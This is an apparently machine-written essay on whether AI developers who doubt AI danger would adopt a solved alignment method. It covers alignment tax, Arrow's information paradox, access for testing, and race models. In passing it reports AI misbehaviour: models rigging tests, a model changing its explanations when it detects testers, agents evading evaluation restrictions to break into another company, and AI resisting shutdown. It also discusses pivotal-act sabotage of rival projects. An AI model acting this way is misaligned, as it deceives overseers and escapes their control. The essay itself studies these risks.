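# If Alignment Were Solved, Would AI Developers Who Doubt the Danger Use the Solution?

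## The problem and the terms it needs

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their developers intend. Most of the literature is about whether anyone can find a method that does this reliably for systems at least as capable as humans. A smaller, mostly informal literature is about whether developers would use such a method if someone found it. The companies and governments that build the most powerful systems would have to apply it, and some of them may not believe that those systems are dangerous.

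The scenario assumes only that the method works, meaning that a developer who applies it correctly gets a system that reliably pursues what the developer intended. It leaves open most of what would decide the outcome. The method might cost nothing, or it might double the price of training. Any competent engineer might be able to confirm that it works, or the argument might be so technical that only a few specialists can check it, and a developer who already doubts the danger would have to take their word. The researcher who finds the method may also work far from the developer who builds the first dangerous system.

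Nobody has such a general method today. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) describes models as becoming more aligned on several measures as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Researchers have only partial fixes. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a study in which AI agents searched for remedies to ten alignment failures. For one of them, deception, the agents improved safety test scores without reducing the model's capability, and their best remedy also worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

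Some writers object to the stipulation that alignment has been solved. *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* criticizes the idea that one team could publish a paper that everyone then implements. If the solution has to keep changing because systems and their adversaries do, a developer has to decide repeatedly whether to adopt it, which gives a reluctant developer more chances to stop. The stipulation is still useful because it separates the technical question from the question of what developers would do with the answer.

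### Terms

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has many definitions. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who chaired an international scientific report on AI safety, defines it as a level of capability at which an AI does at least as well as a human expert at practically any cognitive task, excluding tasks that require physical action. On this definition, an AGI need not be conscious or think as people do.

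*Alignment* can mean that a system behaves morally or, more modestly, that it behaves as its developers intend. The scenario needs only the modest sense, so an *alignment method* is a technique that makes an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend. Such a method does not stop a malicious developer from intending harm. Bengio treats such misuse as part of a separate coordination problem, which is how to keep any person, company or government from abusing AI and how to prevent catastrophic accidents anywhere on the planet. He points out that perfect coordination would make alignment inessential, since everyone could refrain from dangerous experiments. The scenario assumes instead that someone has solved alignment while coordination remains as poor as before.

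A *frontier developer* is a company or state project that builds the most capable AI systems of its time. A *sceptical developer* is a frontier developer that considers AI catastrophe too unlikely to affect its decisions. The *holder* is the researcher or group that has the working alignment method. *Adoption* means that a developer applies the method correctly, whenever it is needed, to the systems that could be dangerous. A developer has not adopted the method if it only announces that it uses it, or if it applies it to public products but not to internal models.

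The *alignment tax* is the extra cost of an aligned system over an equally capable unaligned one. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry in the online forum's reference wiki, includes money, developer time, additional computing power and lost performance in this cost, and describes two extremes. With no tax, developers have no reason to deploy an unaligned system. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all its usefulness, so developers must choose between an unaligned system and none. EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing two ways of dealing with the tax. One is to get developers to pay it, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by making existing algorithms easier to align or by advancing algorithms that are already easier to align.

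The tax can also be negative. *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* urged researchers to aim for techniques so good that everyone would want them, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. No law requires RLHF, but developers use it because a model without it is at a disadvantage, whatever they believe about AI catastrophe.

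A developer also doesn't have to apply a costly safeguard to every action. If the safeguard multiplies the cost of an action by *m* and covers a fraction *f* of all actions, the overall tax is *f*(*m* − 1). *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* gives the example of a hundredfold cost on 0.1% of actions, which adds roughly 10% overall. The saving depends on knowing which actions could be catastrophic. The post suggests that some, such as developing frontier models, are fairly obvious, and that companies can redesign their processes to confine critical work to a small part of the computation. Both steps require judging what is dangerous, and a sceptical developer has the least reason to do that carefully.

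*Leverage* is the holder's power to change what a developer does, through something the developer wants or fears. A holder whose method also produces a better product can sell it to the developer. If the method only removes a danger the developer does not believe in, the holder needs another source of leverage, such as a customer's demand or a legal duty.

### Where the question was asked

LessWrong has hosted much of the informal discussion of AI risk. In August 2022 one of its users asked what would happen if researchers solved AI safety and nobody cared. The user imagined that a solution arrived the following year with the approval of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on the subject, and asked how anyone would get people to follow it. The post listed four reasons for neglect, each of them already at work:

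- AGI still seems very far off, so developers see no need to apply safety methods to the narrow systems they build today.
- The ideas are hard to understand, so developers apply the solution wrongly or fail to apply it at all.
- A developer that follows the solution falls behind its competitors or makes less money.
- A developer has a new idea to try out, and does not care about the concerns or does not believe them.

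Only part of this list is about scepticism. A developer who takes the danger seriously can still misapply a difficult method or fear losing to a rival who skips it, so persuasion alone would leave those two obstacles in place. Some sceptics might adopt a cheap and simple method without changing their minds about the danger, and some people who replied to the post said the outcome would depend on cost or performance.

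Three months earlier, in *Reshaping the AI Industry*, Ruthenis (2022) imagined that someone finds a clever trick that robustly solves alignment but is slightly awkward to implement or adds 10% to the computing power needed to train any given model. With the 10% increase, a developer on a fixed budget would have about 9% less computing power for the model itself. That is a modest sacrifice if the danger is real, but it gains the developer nothing if it is not. Ruthenis considered three outcomes: the whole field adopts the trick, the field ignores it, or the industry's leaders promise to use it once they train a model that feels threatening, but then misjudge when they have done so.

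The post then considers a messier case. Progress in deep learning comes largely from trial and error, so even a solution with sound mathematical foundations might reach engineers as a set of improvised fixes that need fresh tuning for each type of model. Ruthenis also assumed that there will be no agreed warning sign for the first dangerous system. Researchers who thought the fixes pointless would then have to apply them to every sufficiently large model, in every experiment, without once carelessly leaving them out. The strict definition of adoption above reflects this worry.

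Ruthenis concluded from this that getting the AI industry to take the risk seriously is both necessary and sufficient for survival, and that safety researchers solving alignment by themselves is neither. A commenter under the post argued that agreement across the industry would not be sufficient, because computing power keeps getting cheaper and useful ideas keep accumulating, until somebody outside the industry can build an unsafe system. The commenter also doubted that agreement was necessary. Alignment and capability research overlap so heavily that a group able to solve the hard parts of alignment would probably lead in capability too, and would not have to persuade a rival to build the first powerful system safely. Ruthenis replied that alignment work tends to advance capability, but capability work can advance quickly without doing much for alignment. Both relied on intuition. For the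 sake of argument, the scenario adopts Ruthenis's view by assuming that the group with the alignment method does not control all of the most powerful systems.

How much one refusal matters depends on whether aligned systems could hold off an unaligned one. Commenting on another LessWrong post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway*, one reader accepted that attackers may have a large advantage in biotechnology but doubted that they have such an advantage in every field that whoever moves first wins. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic takes a similar view in a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He thinks safety measures are worth having even if only some companies adopt them, because the side with 90% of the resources usually wins and responsible companies' AI systems could help to detect and counter rogue ones. If he is right,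 the holder needs most frontier developers to use the solution, but if attack is much easier than defence, the holder needs all of them to use it.

The same doubt now extends to companies that intend to find the method themselves. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both plan to have AI systems help align more capable successors. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* questions whether they will spend their resources on this when the time comes. Here the holder and the developer are the same company, which could still leave the method unfinished or unused.

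### Three kinds of sceptic

Sceptical developers have different reasons for their low estimates of the danger, so evidence that changes one developer's estimate may not change another's.

Some think that AGI is impossible, or at least decades away. Bengio reports hearing that AI systems merely predict the next word or lack true intelligence. He answers that the danger depends on what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it, and that preparation cannot wait for AGI because laws and treaties take years to put in place. He adds that before ChatGPT most AI researchers, including him, expected abilities of that level to take decades. Events have challenged this form of scepticism more than any other; *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* still finds exponential improvement in early 2026. A developer who holds this view need not reject the method. It can sincerely promise to use the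 method later, but it must then recognise the right moment. A capability test with a threshold that the developer accepts in advance would address this doubt directly.

Such a test does not address the doubts of a developer who expects AGI soon but thinks it will be harmless. News of faster progress may only make that developer keener. Bengio disputes the expectation that AGI will be kind. He argues that a system with a goal of self-preservation would resist shutdown, and that this goal could emerge as a side effect of innocent instructions, because a system can do more towards almost any task if it stays in operation. He also does not expect bargaining to protect people, since deals hold only while neither side can be confident of defeating the other. He acknowledges that scientists disagree widely about loss of control. The relevant evidence is whether capable systems are observed pursuing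 aims that nobody gave them, and whether they do so outside tests designed to provoke it.

Other developers agree that a carelessly built AGI could be dangerous but believe that ordinary methods already prevent this. Will Rinehart defends a similar view in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (2026), arguing that the pressure to release new models has also created strong incentives to build better alignment tools. Bengio replies to the general form of this argument that safety and profit sometimes conflict, as they did for fossil fuel companies and for drug makers in the time of thalidomide. According to *A layman-friendly summary of alignment research*, some researchers expect to achieve alignment by gradually extending existing methods, while others, including staff at major companies, doubt this will work; the reliability of present techniques falls far below the standards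 of civil aviation or nuclear power. Those who doubt this approach worry mainly that training can remove the misbehaviour testers see without removing the underlying tendency.

This last sceptic poses an awkward problem for the holder because the scenario assumes that the new method works, but not that it is the only one that does. The developer loses no safety by refusing if ordinary methods are enough. If they are not, the developer still believes it has already adopted a solution, so the holder has to demonstrate a difference between two systems that both look well behaved. Only a direct comparison on a case where the ordinary method fails would settle their disagreement.

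Indifference to the danger is different from scepticism about it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky suggests that some people in AI might accept a 10% chance of destroying the world for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history. Such people acknowledge the risk and go ahead anyway. Karnofsky mentions them alongside the disbelievers to argue that many developers do not secretly wish to slow down, so an arrangement that only frees them from competitive pressure would change little. He has an interest in this conclusion because it helps to justify working at a frontier company, and his wife co-founded Anthropic and holds a large financial stake in it. The claim can at least be checked against what developers say and do.

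No one has yet had a working alignment method to offer a developer who doubted the danger, so all the evidence is indirect. Informal arguments and race models can show which assumptions lead a developer to refuse. Experiments can measure what developers give up by using today's partial methods and how people behave in a simplified race, and surveys can record what developers say they believe. The practices AI companies have adopted, the laws and agreements that bind them, and the history of safety inventions in other industries show how organisations treated real safeguards, though none of these safeguards was a complete solution to the danger it addressed.

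## Why a working method may give its holder little leverage

A researcher who finds an alignment method can publish it, license it, take it to a developer, build a system with it, or ask a government to require it. All of these make the method available to someone, but a developer who doubts the danger also needs a reason to use it.

### What the holder can do

Publishing the method is the simplest course. It costs almost nothing, reaches every developer at once and lets specialists look for mistakes. But it also gives away whatever the holder could have traded for a promise, and a sceptical developer can admire the paper without using the method. Publication may even do harm by leaving less time before AGI. In an online discussion in September 2021, Yudkowsky complained that AI researchers earn status and higher salaries by publishing, and that each step from a quiet internal result to a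 demonstration, a paper, released code and a released model shortens that time. An alignment method that also made AI more useful could do the same, because a developer could take the parts that improve performance and leave the rest.

A patent on an alignment method may give its holder little leverage over sceptical developers, because a patent only lets its owner stop others from using an invention. Manufacturers pay for permission to make a drug because they want to sell it. A sceptical developer doesn't want the alignment method, so it has little reason to accept the conditions a licence might carry, such as applying the method to internal models as well as products. Refusing permission would deny the developer nothing it wanted and would make the world less safe.

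Joining a developer gives the holder computing power, access to the most capable models and colleagues who can turn a theory into working code. But the holder then has to compete for attention, because companies have more alignment ideas than they can support in production. Each idea put into production needs staff, uses computing power and may slow down the model's answers. One commenter in the online debate expected companies to choose among theories based on their existing expertise, their current systems and their leaders' intuitions.

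Someone who joins a developer that already worries about AI, bringing a working method, has persuaded nobody new, and the developer may keep the method as a trade secret if it is commercially valuable. Companies do sometimes cooperate, and Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports joint safety work by three competitors. But all three say they worry about the danger, so the method could spread among them without reaching a sceptic.

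Someone with a working method would not need to persuade anyone if they built the first powerful system themselves, at least until somebody else built one. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky said he had a few ideas he could try, but he would need a sizeable machine-learning project that was closed to outsiders and staffed by trustworthy people. He did not think one existed. A participant answered that five such people and enough computing power seemed obtainable. That might be enough to test an idea, but to build the first AGI, the team would have to outpace companies with far larger budgets.

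A government can force an unwilling developer to use the method, but the holder must first convince officials, who have reasons to suspect anyone asking for safety rules. When AI companies sought legal protection to cooperate on safety, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He meant that established companies might be protecting themselves from competitors. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many people in the industry are sincere about safety, but adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals. A lone researcher has no market position to defend, though one with a patent on the method would profit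 from a law requiring it. Like a sceptical developer, officials would also need a way to tell whether the method works.

### Arrow's information paradox

Suppose a developer would pay money or make promises to get the method if it knew the method worked. To show that it works, the holder has to explain it. Once the developer understands the explanation, it has the method and no longer needs to offer anything in return. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox, after Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962). *NDAI Agreements* (2025) illustrates it with John Harrison, the clockmaker whose chronometer let sailors find their longitude. After he revealed his invention, the elites who judged it had little incentive to pay him.

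Arrow suggested that a buyer who cannot inspect information may estimate its value from the average value of similar information in the past. A developer who judges a new alignment proposal by earlier ones will expect little from it, even if it is correct.

Legal protection helps, since a patent owner can disclose an invention and still charge for it. Arrow doubted that any law could protect information completely. Using information in production reveals part of it, employees take it with them when they change jobs, and it is hard to define precisely enough to distinguish it from similar information. In his example, a patent might cover the uses of a metal found to resist heat, but an inventor prompted by that finding to test chemically related metals is also using the discovery. An alignment method could be even harder to protect, because a developer could train its models by a similar procedure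 without anyone outside knowing.

A holder who doesn't want money may not mind that the method is hard to own. Arrow pointed out that the difficulty of owning information is an advantage when the aim is to distribute information that already exists. But the holder loses the power to set conditions, because a developer that already has the method doesn't need to promise to apply it to internal models or to delay a release until the checks are complete.

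Later work suggests that the paradox is less general than it looks. Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's paradox and markets for nonproprietary information*, argues that a buyer can often learn what a piece of information is about without learning the information itself. The most that the buyer will then pay is

*p* = *κ* × *ρ* × *v*

Here *κ* is the seller's capability, the probability that the seller has the knowledge; *ρ* is the seller's reliability, the probability that the seller will pass it on honestly after payment; and *v* is the knowledge's relevance, or what it is worth to the buyer. If a developer would gain $100 million from a working method, thinks there is a 50% chance that the holder has one, and is 80% sure of honest disclosure, it should be willing to pay up to $40 million without seeing the method.

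A holder with a good record or an expensive research programme can raise *κ*. But if the developer thinks the method removes a danger that does not exist, *v* is close to zero and so is the price, however credible the holder is. Arrow's paradox explains how a holder can fail to sell the method to a developer who would want it, but a sceptical developer might not want it even after reading it in full.

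Leppälä describes how the economists Anton and Yao modelled a way round the paradox. The inventor tells one firm everything for free, then threatens to tell its competitors unless it pays. The threat works because the firm wants to keep its advantage. With an alignment method, the holder would be threatening to make the competitors' systems safer, which would not harm a sceptical developer unless the method also improved the competitors' products. And if the developer paid for silence, the holder would have to keep the method from everyone else, which would defeat the purpose.

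Anton and Yao also considered an inventor who reveals part of an invention to signal the value of the rest. The holder could do this by letting developers examine a system aligned with the method while keeping the procedure secret. *NDAI Agreements* proposes that AI agents for the buyer and the seller examine the invention and bargain over it inside a trusted execution environment, a secure part of a computer that outsiders cannot read. If the agents reached no agreement, the environment would provably delete the invention and the record of their talks.

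Negotiating through AI agents would let a developer evaluate the method without keeping it, but only if both sides trusted their agents to represent them faithfully, which is itself an alignment problem. A sceptical developer's agent would still offer a low price. The agents would also need evidence that the method works on frontier systems, which they could not get from reading a description of it.

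### The testing problem

An alignment method is meant to work on very capable systems, so the persuasive evidence is a test on one. An outsider cannot afford to train such a system, and usually cannot inspect the parameters of the models that companies sell access to. The commenter who described how companies choose among theories also thought that ideas are common, realistic experiments are much rarer, and the engineering needed to turn a prototype into part of a product is rarer still. Adopting an outsider's theory might mean scrapping work that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so on this view a company would change direction only for a clear gain in capability or efficiency.

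The other party to that exchange found this too pessimistic. In their view, some alignment ideas suit systems that nobody is building, but others suit the language models that companies make, and the big companies would adopt a more reliable method for those models if its alignment tax were low. The two positions are compatible, because a method can work before anyone has evidence that it does. Until someone runs the experiment, a developer can't easily tell whether the holder has a correct method or a plausible mistake. The experiment requires the developer's equipment, which a sceptical developer sees little reason to lend.

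Some outsiders gained better access in 2026. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed to open its internal systems to Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. They may receive source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse models while they train. The agreement followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ITPro attributes the agreement partly to political pressure. OpenAI chose these four organisations, mainly to check its own safeguards. A researcher with a competing method has no comparable right to such access, least of all at a company that doubts the danger.

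A successful test inside one company might not persuade another. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. The companies and evaluators had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. Whatever terms they agree on, information about a model's risks can overlap with information about how the company built it, so a holder who proved the method at one company might have only a redacted report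 to show a sceptical rival.

The holder could test the method without the companies' cooperation by using open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate from September 2026 that these models trail the leading closed American models by just over four months, so the test could be fairly close to the frontier. However, retraining such a model takes a lot of computing power, and a sceptic can always object that the next generation will be different.

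Test results may also be ambiguous. Tom's Hardware reports that in one of OpenAI's internal tests of how models use computers, misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% with its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A developer who trusts ordinary methods could take this drop as proof that they work. But OpenAI also found that Astra began to recognise when testers were watching it and changed its explanations accordingly, so its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The same doubt would apply to a demonstration of the holder's own method.

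### Why rivals might adopt it anyway

The holder needs little leverage if developers would adopt the method for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Alignment failures already annoy customers. Many faults of present AI systems are cases of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once someone optimises for it. A model rewarded for approval may flatter its users, and one rewarded for passing software tests may rig the tests. One respondent to the 2022 question expected a solution that performed well to be popular for this reason, long before anyone built an AGI. The respondent conceded that preventing such faults in the short term is easier than solving alignment in full. A developer who only wants satisfied customers could therefore prevent those faults without adopting the full solution.

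Another argument, from early 2023, is that a company that wants to win the race to AGI should invest heavily in alignment, because an ambiguous answer about safety could keep its system off the market. Society would not let a company release an AI system that many experts gave a 10% chance of destroying humanity, just as no regulator would approve a drug with such a risk. The argument holds even if nobody believes in catastrophe, because a company could hardly deploy a model throughout the economy if it could not stop the model from breaking the law. Its author compared the likely public reaction to the early response to covid, when the United States went from inattention to lockdown within weeks, and admitted that the response to AGI might be just as incompetent. But even if safety became a big barrier to deployment in only half of possible futures, a solution would still be extremely valuable.

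This gives a sceptical developer a motive that depends on what other people believe. The developer also benefits from anything that reassures those people, whether or not it aligns the system. One critic replied that good rules for deployment are hard to write, and that rules for development, which will eventually be necessary, are much harder. A dangerous system can do damage before any customer has it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after evading the restrictions on an internal evaluation. The episode supports the prediction of public pressure, but OpenAI responded by letting in more evaluators, which does not commit it to any new alignment technique.

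Companies could adopt alignment methods for profit, even without public alarm. Staff at Elicit, a company that sells an AI research assistant, use the term *alignment windfall* for an investment that a company expects both to help align very powerful AI and to improve its finances over the next 3 to 12 months. RLHF is one of their examples. A volunteer who tested an early version of GPT-4, built only to be helpful, found it totally amoral; at one point it suggested targeted assassination to slow AI progress. Further training made the model safer and easier to sell. Elicit's own product uses factored cognition, which splits a task into small steps that people can check separately. Its customers value this checking because their reputations depend on the answers.

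Elicit has an interest in this idea, but its staff also list safety work that usually costs money, such as detecting misbehaviour that never appears in ordinary use or preventing a system from seeking power. A system that acquires resources for itself may even be more profitable for a while. The period of 3 to 12 months also matters, because a method whose benefits begin with the first dangerous system brings no profit this year. A company that discovers a profitable method also has a motive to hide it from competitors, so the method may spread more widely if an independent researcher finds and publishes it.

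Imitation could then spread the method further. Training a frontier model is so expensive that a latecomer has good reason to repeat whatever worked for the leader, or to license the leader's system. Some alignment researchers have concluded that the powerful AI systems of any period will probably all be aligned or all be misaligned. One compared the systems to fighter planes, which differ little between rival air forces of the same era.

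A reader asked why a second company would pay for alignment work that added nothing to everyday performance. The reply was that anybody building an AI system will want it aligned, and that copying a proven strategy is the least risky way to do it. That may be true of a developer who thinks alignment takes special effort. A sceptic can copy the parts that make the model perform and leave out the parts whose purpose it doubts. Another reader expected developers to share algorithms but fine-tune their models (train them further) for different tasks, which could leave some aligned and others not. And if a sceptical developer builds the first impressive system without the method, later developers will copy that system instead.

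These incentives affect the three kinds of sceptic differently:

| Reason to adopt the method | Developer thinks AGI is far off | Developer thinks AGI will be harmless | Developer thinks ordinary methods are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fixes faults that customers notice | Uses it in current products | Uses it in current products | Uses it only if customers can see an improvement on existing fixes |
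| The public demands proof of safety | Waits until the demand affects sales or permits | Complies, but does no more than the public asks | Offers its existing methods as the proof |
| It raises profits within a year | Adopts it | Adopts it | Adopts it if the gain exceeds the cost of replacing procedures it trusts |
| A successful rival used it | Copies the parts that help today's systems | Copies it, minus anything that slows the system down | Copies it only if the rival's product is clearly better |

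The developer that trusts ordinary methods is the hardest to move, because it can meet most of these demands with something it already has.

Another reply to the 2022 question argued that the outcome depends on cost. If the method is cheap, projects will probably use it, because safety is one more item to check off for the product. But their version may differ from the holder's proposal or even become its opposite, as sometimes happens when software companies try to become "agile", a style of working meant to replace heavy planning with quick adjustment. If the method is expensive, projects will avoid it, unless rich companies lobby to make it compulsory to drive out poorer competitors. Those companies might then invent a corporate version of safety that keeps some of the rituals but ignores important parts that are inconvenient.

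Customers and regulators reward the parts of a method that they can see, so a developer under pressure will probably drop the parts they can't see first, such as a slow check that engineers must repeat on every internal model. Skipping RLHF makes the product worse, but skipping a test for hidden goals gets the developer the same product sooner. A holder choosing between two equally reliable methods should therefore prefer the one in which the steps that make a model safe also make it perform well.

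### Whether one aligned system is enough

The holder might not need to win over every developer. The person who expected developers to adopt the method for its performance also expected respected researchers to endorse it, which gave it a decent chance of reaching the first project to build a powerful system. That project would then have a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a lead large enough to overpower any rival, and refusals by slower developers would no longer matter. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes relying on a single dominant, aligned system as very risky, and as largely the stated strategy of leading Western companies. It discusses an alternative, a fairly stable balance among many AIs that both compete and cooperate.

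In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky doubted that any lead would last. He expected a second developer to build AGI between 3 months and 2 years after the first. He imagined that DeepMind succeeded first and chose not to run its system at a dangerous level. Unless somebody stole the code immediately, another group would catch up within a year, and if that group was Anthropic, it might hold back too. About two years later, the technology would start to reach Facebook's AI laboratory, hobbyists and intelligence agencies. Three cautious groups could not save the world if a fourth added computing power until its system became lethal. Yudkowsky thought many developers at the time would go ahead eagerly because they found AGI exciting or profitable and did not expect it to destroy anything.

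A participant objected that an aligned AGI could help stop the next group. Yudkowsky answered that nobody could align a sufficiently powerful system in the time available. A working alignment method would remove much of that difficulty, but his concern about timing would still apply. He expected even a miraculous breakthrough to need some minimum amount of work before anyone could use it. The gap of about four months between closed and open-weight models is near the short end of his range, although that gap is between current products, not AGIs. A developer with an aligned system might have only months to act before others caught up.

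The most drastic thing the holder of a working method could do is perform a *pivotal act*, which prevents anyone else from developing AGI. Some people use the term for taking permanent control of the world. Others mean only preventing any other AGI from taking such control for the foreseeable future, which might be much easier. Yudkowsky had in mind an AGI able to design microscopic machines powerful enough to stop every other project. A weaker system would have to break into rival projects' computers, sabotage their work and watch for new projects.

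Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway* considers what might happen if nobody performs a pivotal act. Herd assumes that the first AGIs will obey whoever controls them, partly because people who run AGI projects like power. If AI improves gradually, a pivotal act would be difficult and perhaps bloody, and the people in charge may lack the nerve for it. More and more owners would then acquire AGIs that can improve their own design. Herd compares their position to a one-round prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which everyone would do better if all kept the peace but each gains by attacking first. An attacker could hide, build self-replicating factories in a remote place and develop new weapons there. Herd expects the least scrupulous owner to do this first, because better people will hesitate to risk mass destruction.

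If he is right, even universal adoption of the alignment method would not bring safety. Herd later added that the danger now seemed so obvious to him that he thought the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act after all, even at some risk.

One commenter saw a contradiction in the argument, because the first attacker can win only if a pivotal act is feasible. If a pivotal act is too hard, the first attacker cannot stop a later AGI from displacing it. Herd replied that an act can be feasible but still dangerous enough for responsible owners to postpone it, perhaps until the worst owner performs it. Another commenter pointed out that every owner would have superhuman advice, so an AI that foresaw a disaster would presumably warn its owner, and would recommend cooperation if that were better for most participants. Herd hoped cooperation would be better but was not sure.

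The main disagreement was about whether attackers have a general advantage over defenders. One commenter doubted it, arguing that both sides can use AI to multiply their resources, so a defender who starts with more will stay ahead. Herd answered that the attacker would start multiplying resources first, because other owners would be reluctant to turn the moon, let alone the Earth, over to military production.

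That delay can erase a large advantage in resources. Suppose the defenders begin with 90% of all resources, the attacker begins with 10%, and each side's resources double at the same rate once it starts. If they start together, the defenders keep their 90%. To match them, the attacker needs a head start of log₂ 9, or about 3.2, doublings. The defenders therefore have about three years to notice what is happening if resources double every year, but only about three months if they double every month.

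Herd also suspected that attackers have a physical advantage, since releasing a great deal of energy is easier than building something to withstand it, but he admitted that the balance between attack and defence is unknown. Another commenter, whose plans depended on the answer, knew of no literature on it and was relying on an old forum post and a social media poll with 30 votes. With so little evidence, no holder should rely heavily on either answer.

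A pivotal act has other problems, which commenters raised under *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway*. It would be illegal, because it would mean breaking into computers in other countries and damaging property or even harming people, and AI companies generally obey the law. One commenter saw no indication that any company was planning one. Governments might be more willing to act, but they would risk a war without knowing how far their rivals had got. The United States did not stop the Soviet atomic project before it produced a bomb, although doing so might have preserved an American monopoly. An AI strong enough to block every other project would probably also let its owner dominate the world, perhaps permanently. And if most people did not believe in the danger, they would see the sabotage as an attack on humanity and try to shut the AI down. Sceptical developers would be among the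 first targets of the sabotage and would have no reason to regard it as protection.

Relying on a decisive strategic advantage is hardly safer. If AI improves gradually, other leading companies will have similar systems soon after the first, and secrets are hard to keep. Yudkowsky thought that if 150 employees knew a company's important ideas, some would eventually talk about them in front of outsiders. The plan also works only if the leading developer has adopted the method. A holder who joins a company for this reason is betting that it will win the race, but a developer that doubts the danger could win instead.

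Herd ended with the hope of a less violent outcome. The first people to control a superhuman AGI might understand the danger after talking with it, declare a worldwide moratorium on further AGI development and use their systems to enforce it with as little force as possible. They would share the benefits widely to give other governments a reason to accept the moratorium. They could impose it on developers who had fallen behind, but they would need the consent of anyone who already had a comparable AGI, and a sceptical developer with one would see no reason to stop.

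## What race models say about a developer who doubts the danger

Race models quantify these incentives. Most assume that every developer knows the true risk, so they need adapting to describe a sceptical developer. The worked example below, which is not taken from any published model, shows where a developer's belief about the risk enters its decision.

### A rule for adoption

Suppose a developer has a probability *q* of winning the race. To the developer, winning safely is worth 1, losing is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −*d*, whoever causes it. If the developer wins without the alignment method, it expects to cause a disaster with probability *p*. The method removes that risk but cuts the developer's chance of winning by a fraction *t*, from *q* to *q*(1 − *t*). If a rival wins, it causes a disaster with probability *r*.

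Without the method, the developer's expected payoff is

*q*[(1 − *p*) − *pd*] − (1 − *q*)*rd*

With the method, it is

*q*(1 − *t*) − [1 − *q*(1 − *t*)]*rd*

Subtracting the first from the second leaves *q*[*p*(1 + *d*) − *t*(1 + *rd*)]. The developer therefore does at least as well by adopting the method when

*p*(1 + *d*) ≥ *t*(1 + *rd*)

The left side is the developer's risk from winning without the method. With probability *p*, it loses the prize, worth 1, and suffers a disaster, a further loss of *d*. The right side is the developer's loss from adopting the method. It loses a fraction *t* of the races it would otherwise win, and in each of those a rival wins instead and may cause a disaster itself.

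If a method cuts the chance of winning by 10%, a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and the rival poses no danger, a developer adopts the method only when *p* is above 1%. A developer that puts its own risk at 0.1% therefore refuses the method, while one that puts it at 20% adopts it, even if both have the same equipment and rivals and consider a disaster equally bad.

| Cut in chance of winning (*t*) | Cost of disaster (*d*) | Rival's risk (*r*) | Lowest *p* at which the developer adopts |
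|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 0 | 1% |
| 10% | 9 | 20% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 99 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 99 | 20% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 0 | any | 10% |
| 1% | 9 | 0 | 0.1% |
| 0 | any | any | 0 |

Persuading a sceptic that a disaster would be worse than it thinks lowers the threshold, but only to a limit if its rival is also dangerous. With a harmless rival, raising *d* from 9 to 99 lowers the threshold to 0.1%. With a rival whose own risk is 20%, the threshold never falls below *tr*, or 2%, however large *d* becomes, because losing the race can end in the same disaster. This limit applies to a developer that trusts its own ordinary methods but not its competitors'.

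Reducing how much the method hurts a developer's chance of winning makes every developer more willing to use it. If the rival is harmless and *d* is 9, the developer who puts the danger at 0.1% accepts any method that takes away up to 1% of its chance of winning. At *t* = 0 the right side is zero, so every developer adopts the method or is indifferent, and their disagreement about the danger no longer matters.

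A penalty can also lead a developer who doubts the danger to use the method. If customers or a court take a share *f* of the prize from any winner that did not use it, *f* is added to the left side of the rule without being multiplied by the developer's estimate of the risk. With a harmless rival, a penalty of 9% of the prize is enough to get the developer who puts the risk at 0.1% to use the method.

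The rule does not depend on *q*, the chance of winning, so a leader and a laggard who face the same *t* should make the same choice. People may not behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which lagging players were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The rule also covers a single decision, whereas adoption takes many.

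### The first race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) started this line of work. It models *n* teams that each have some capability *c* and choose a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Losing teams cannot cause one.

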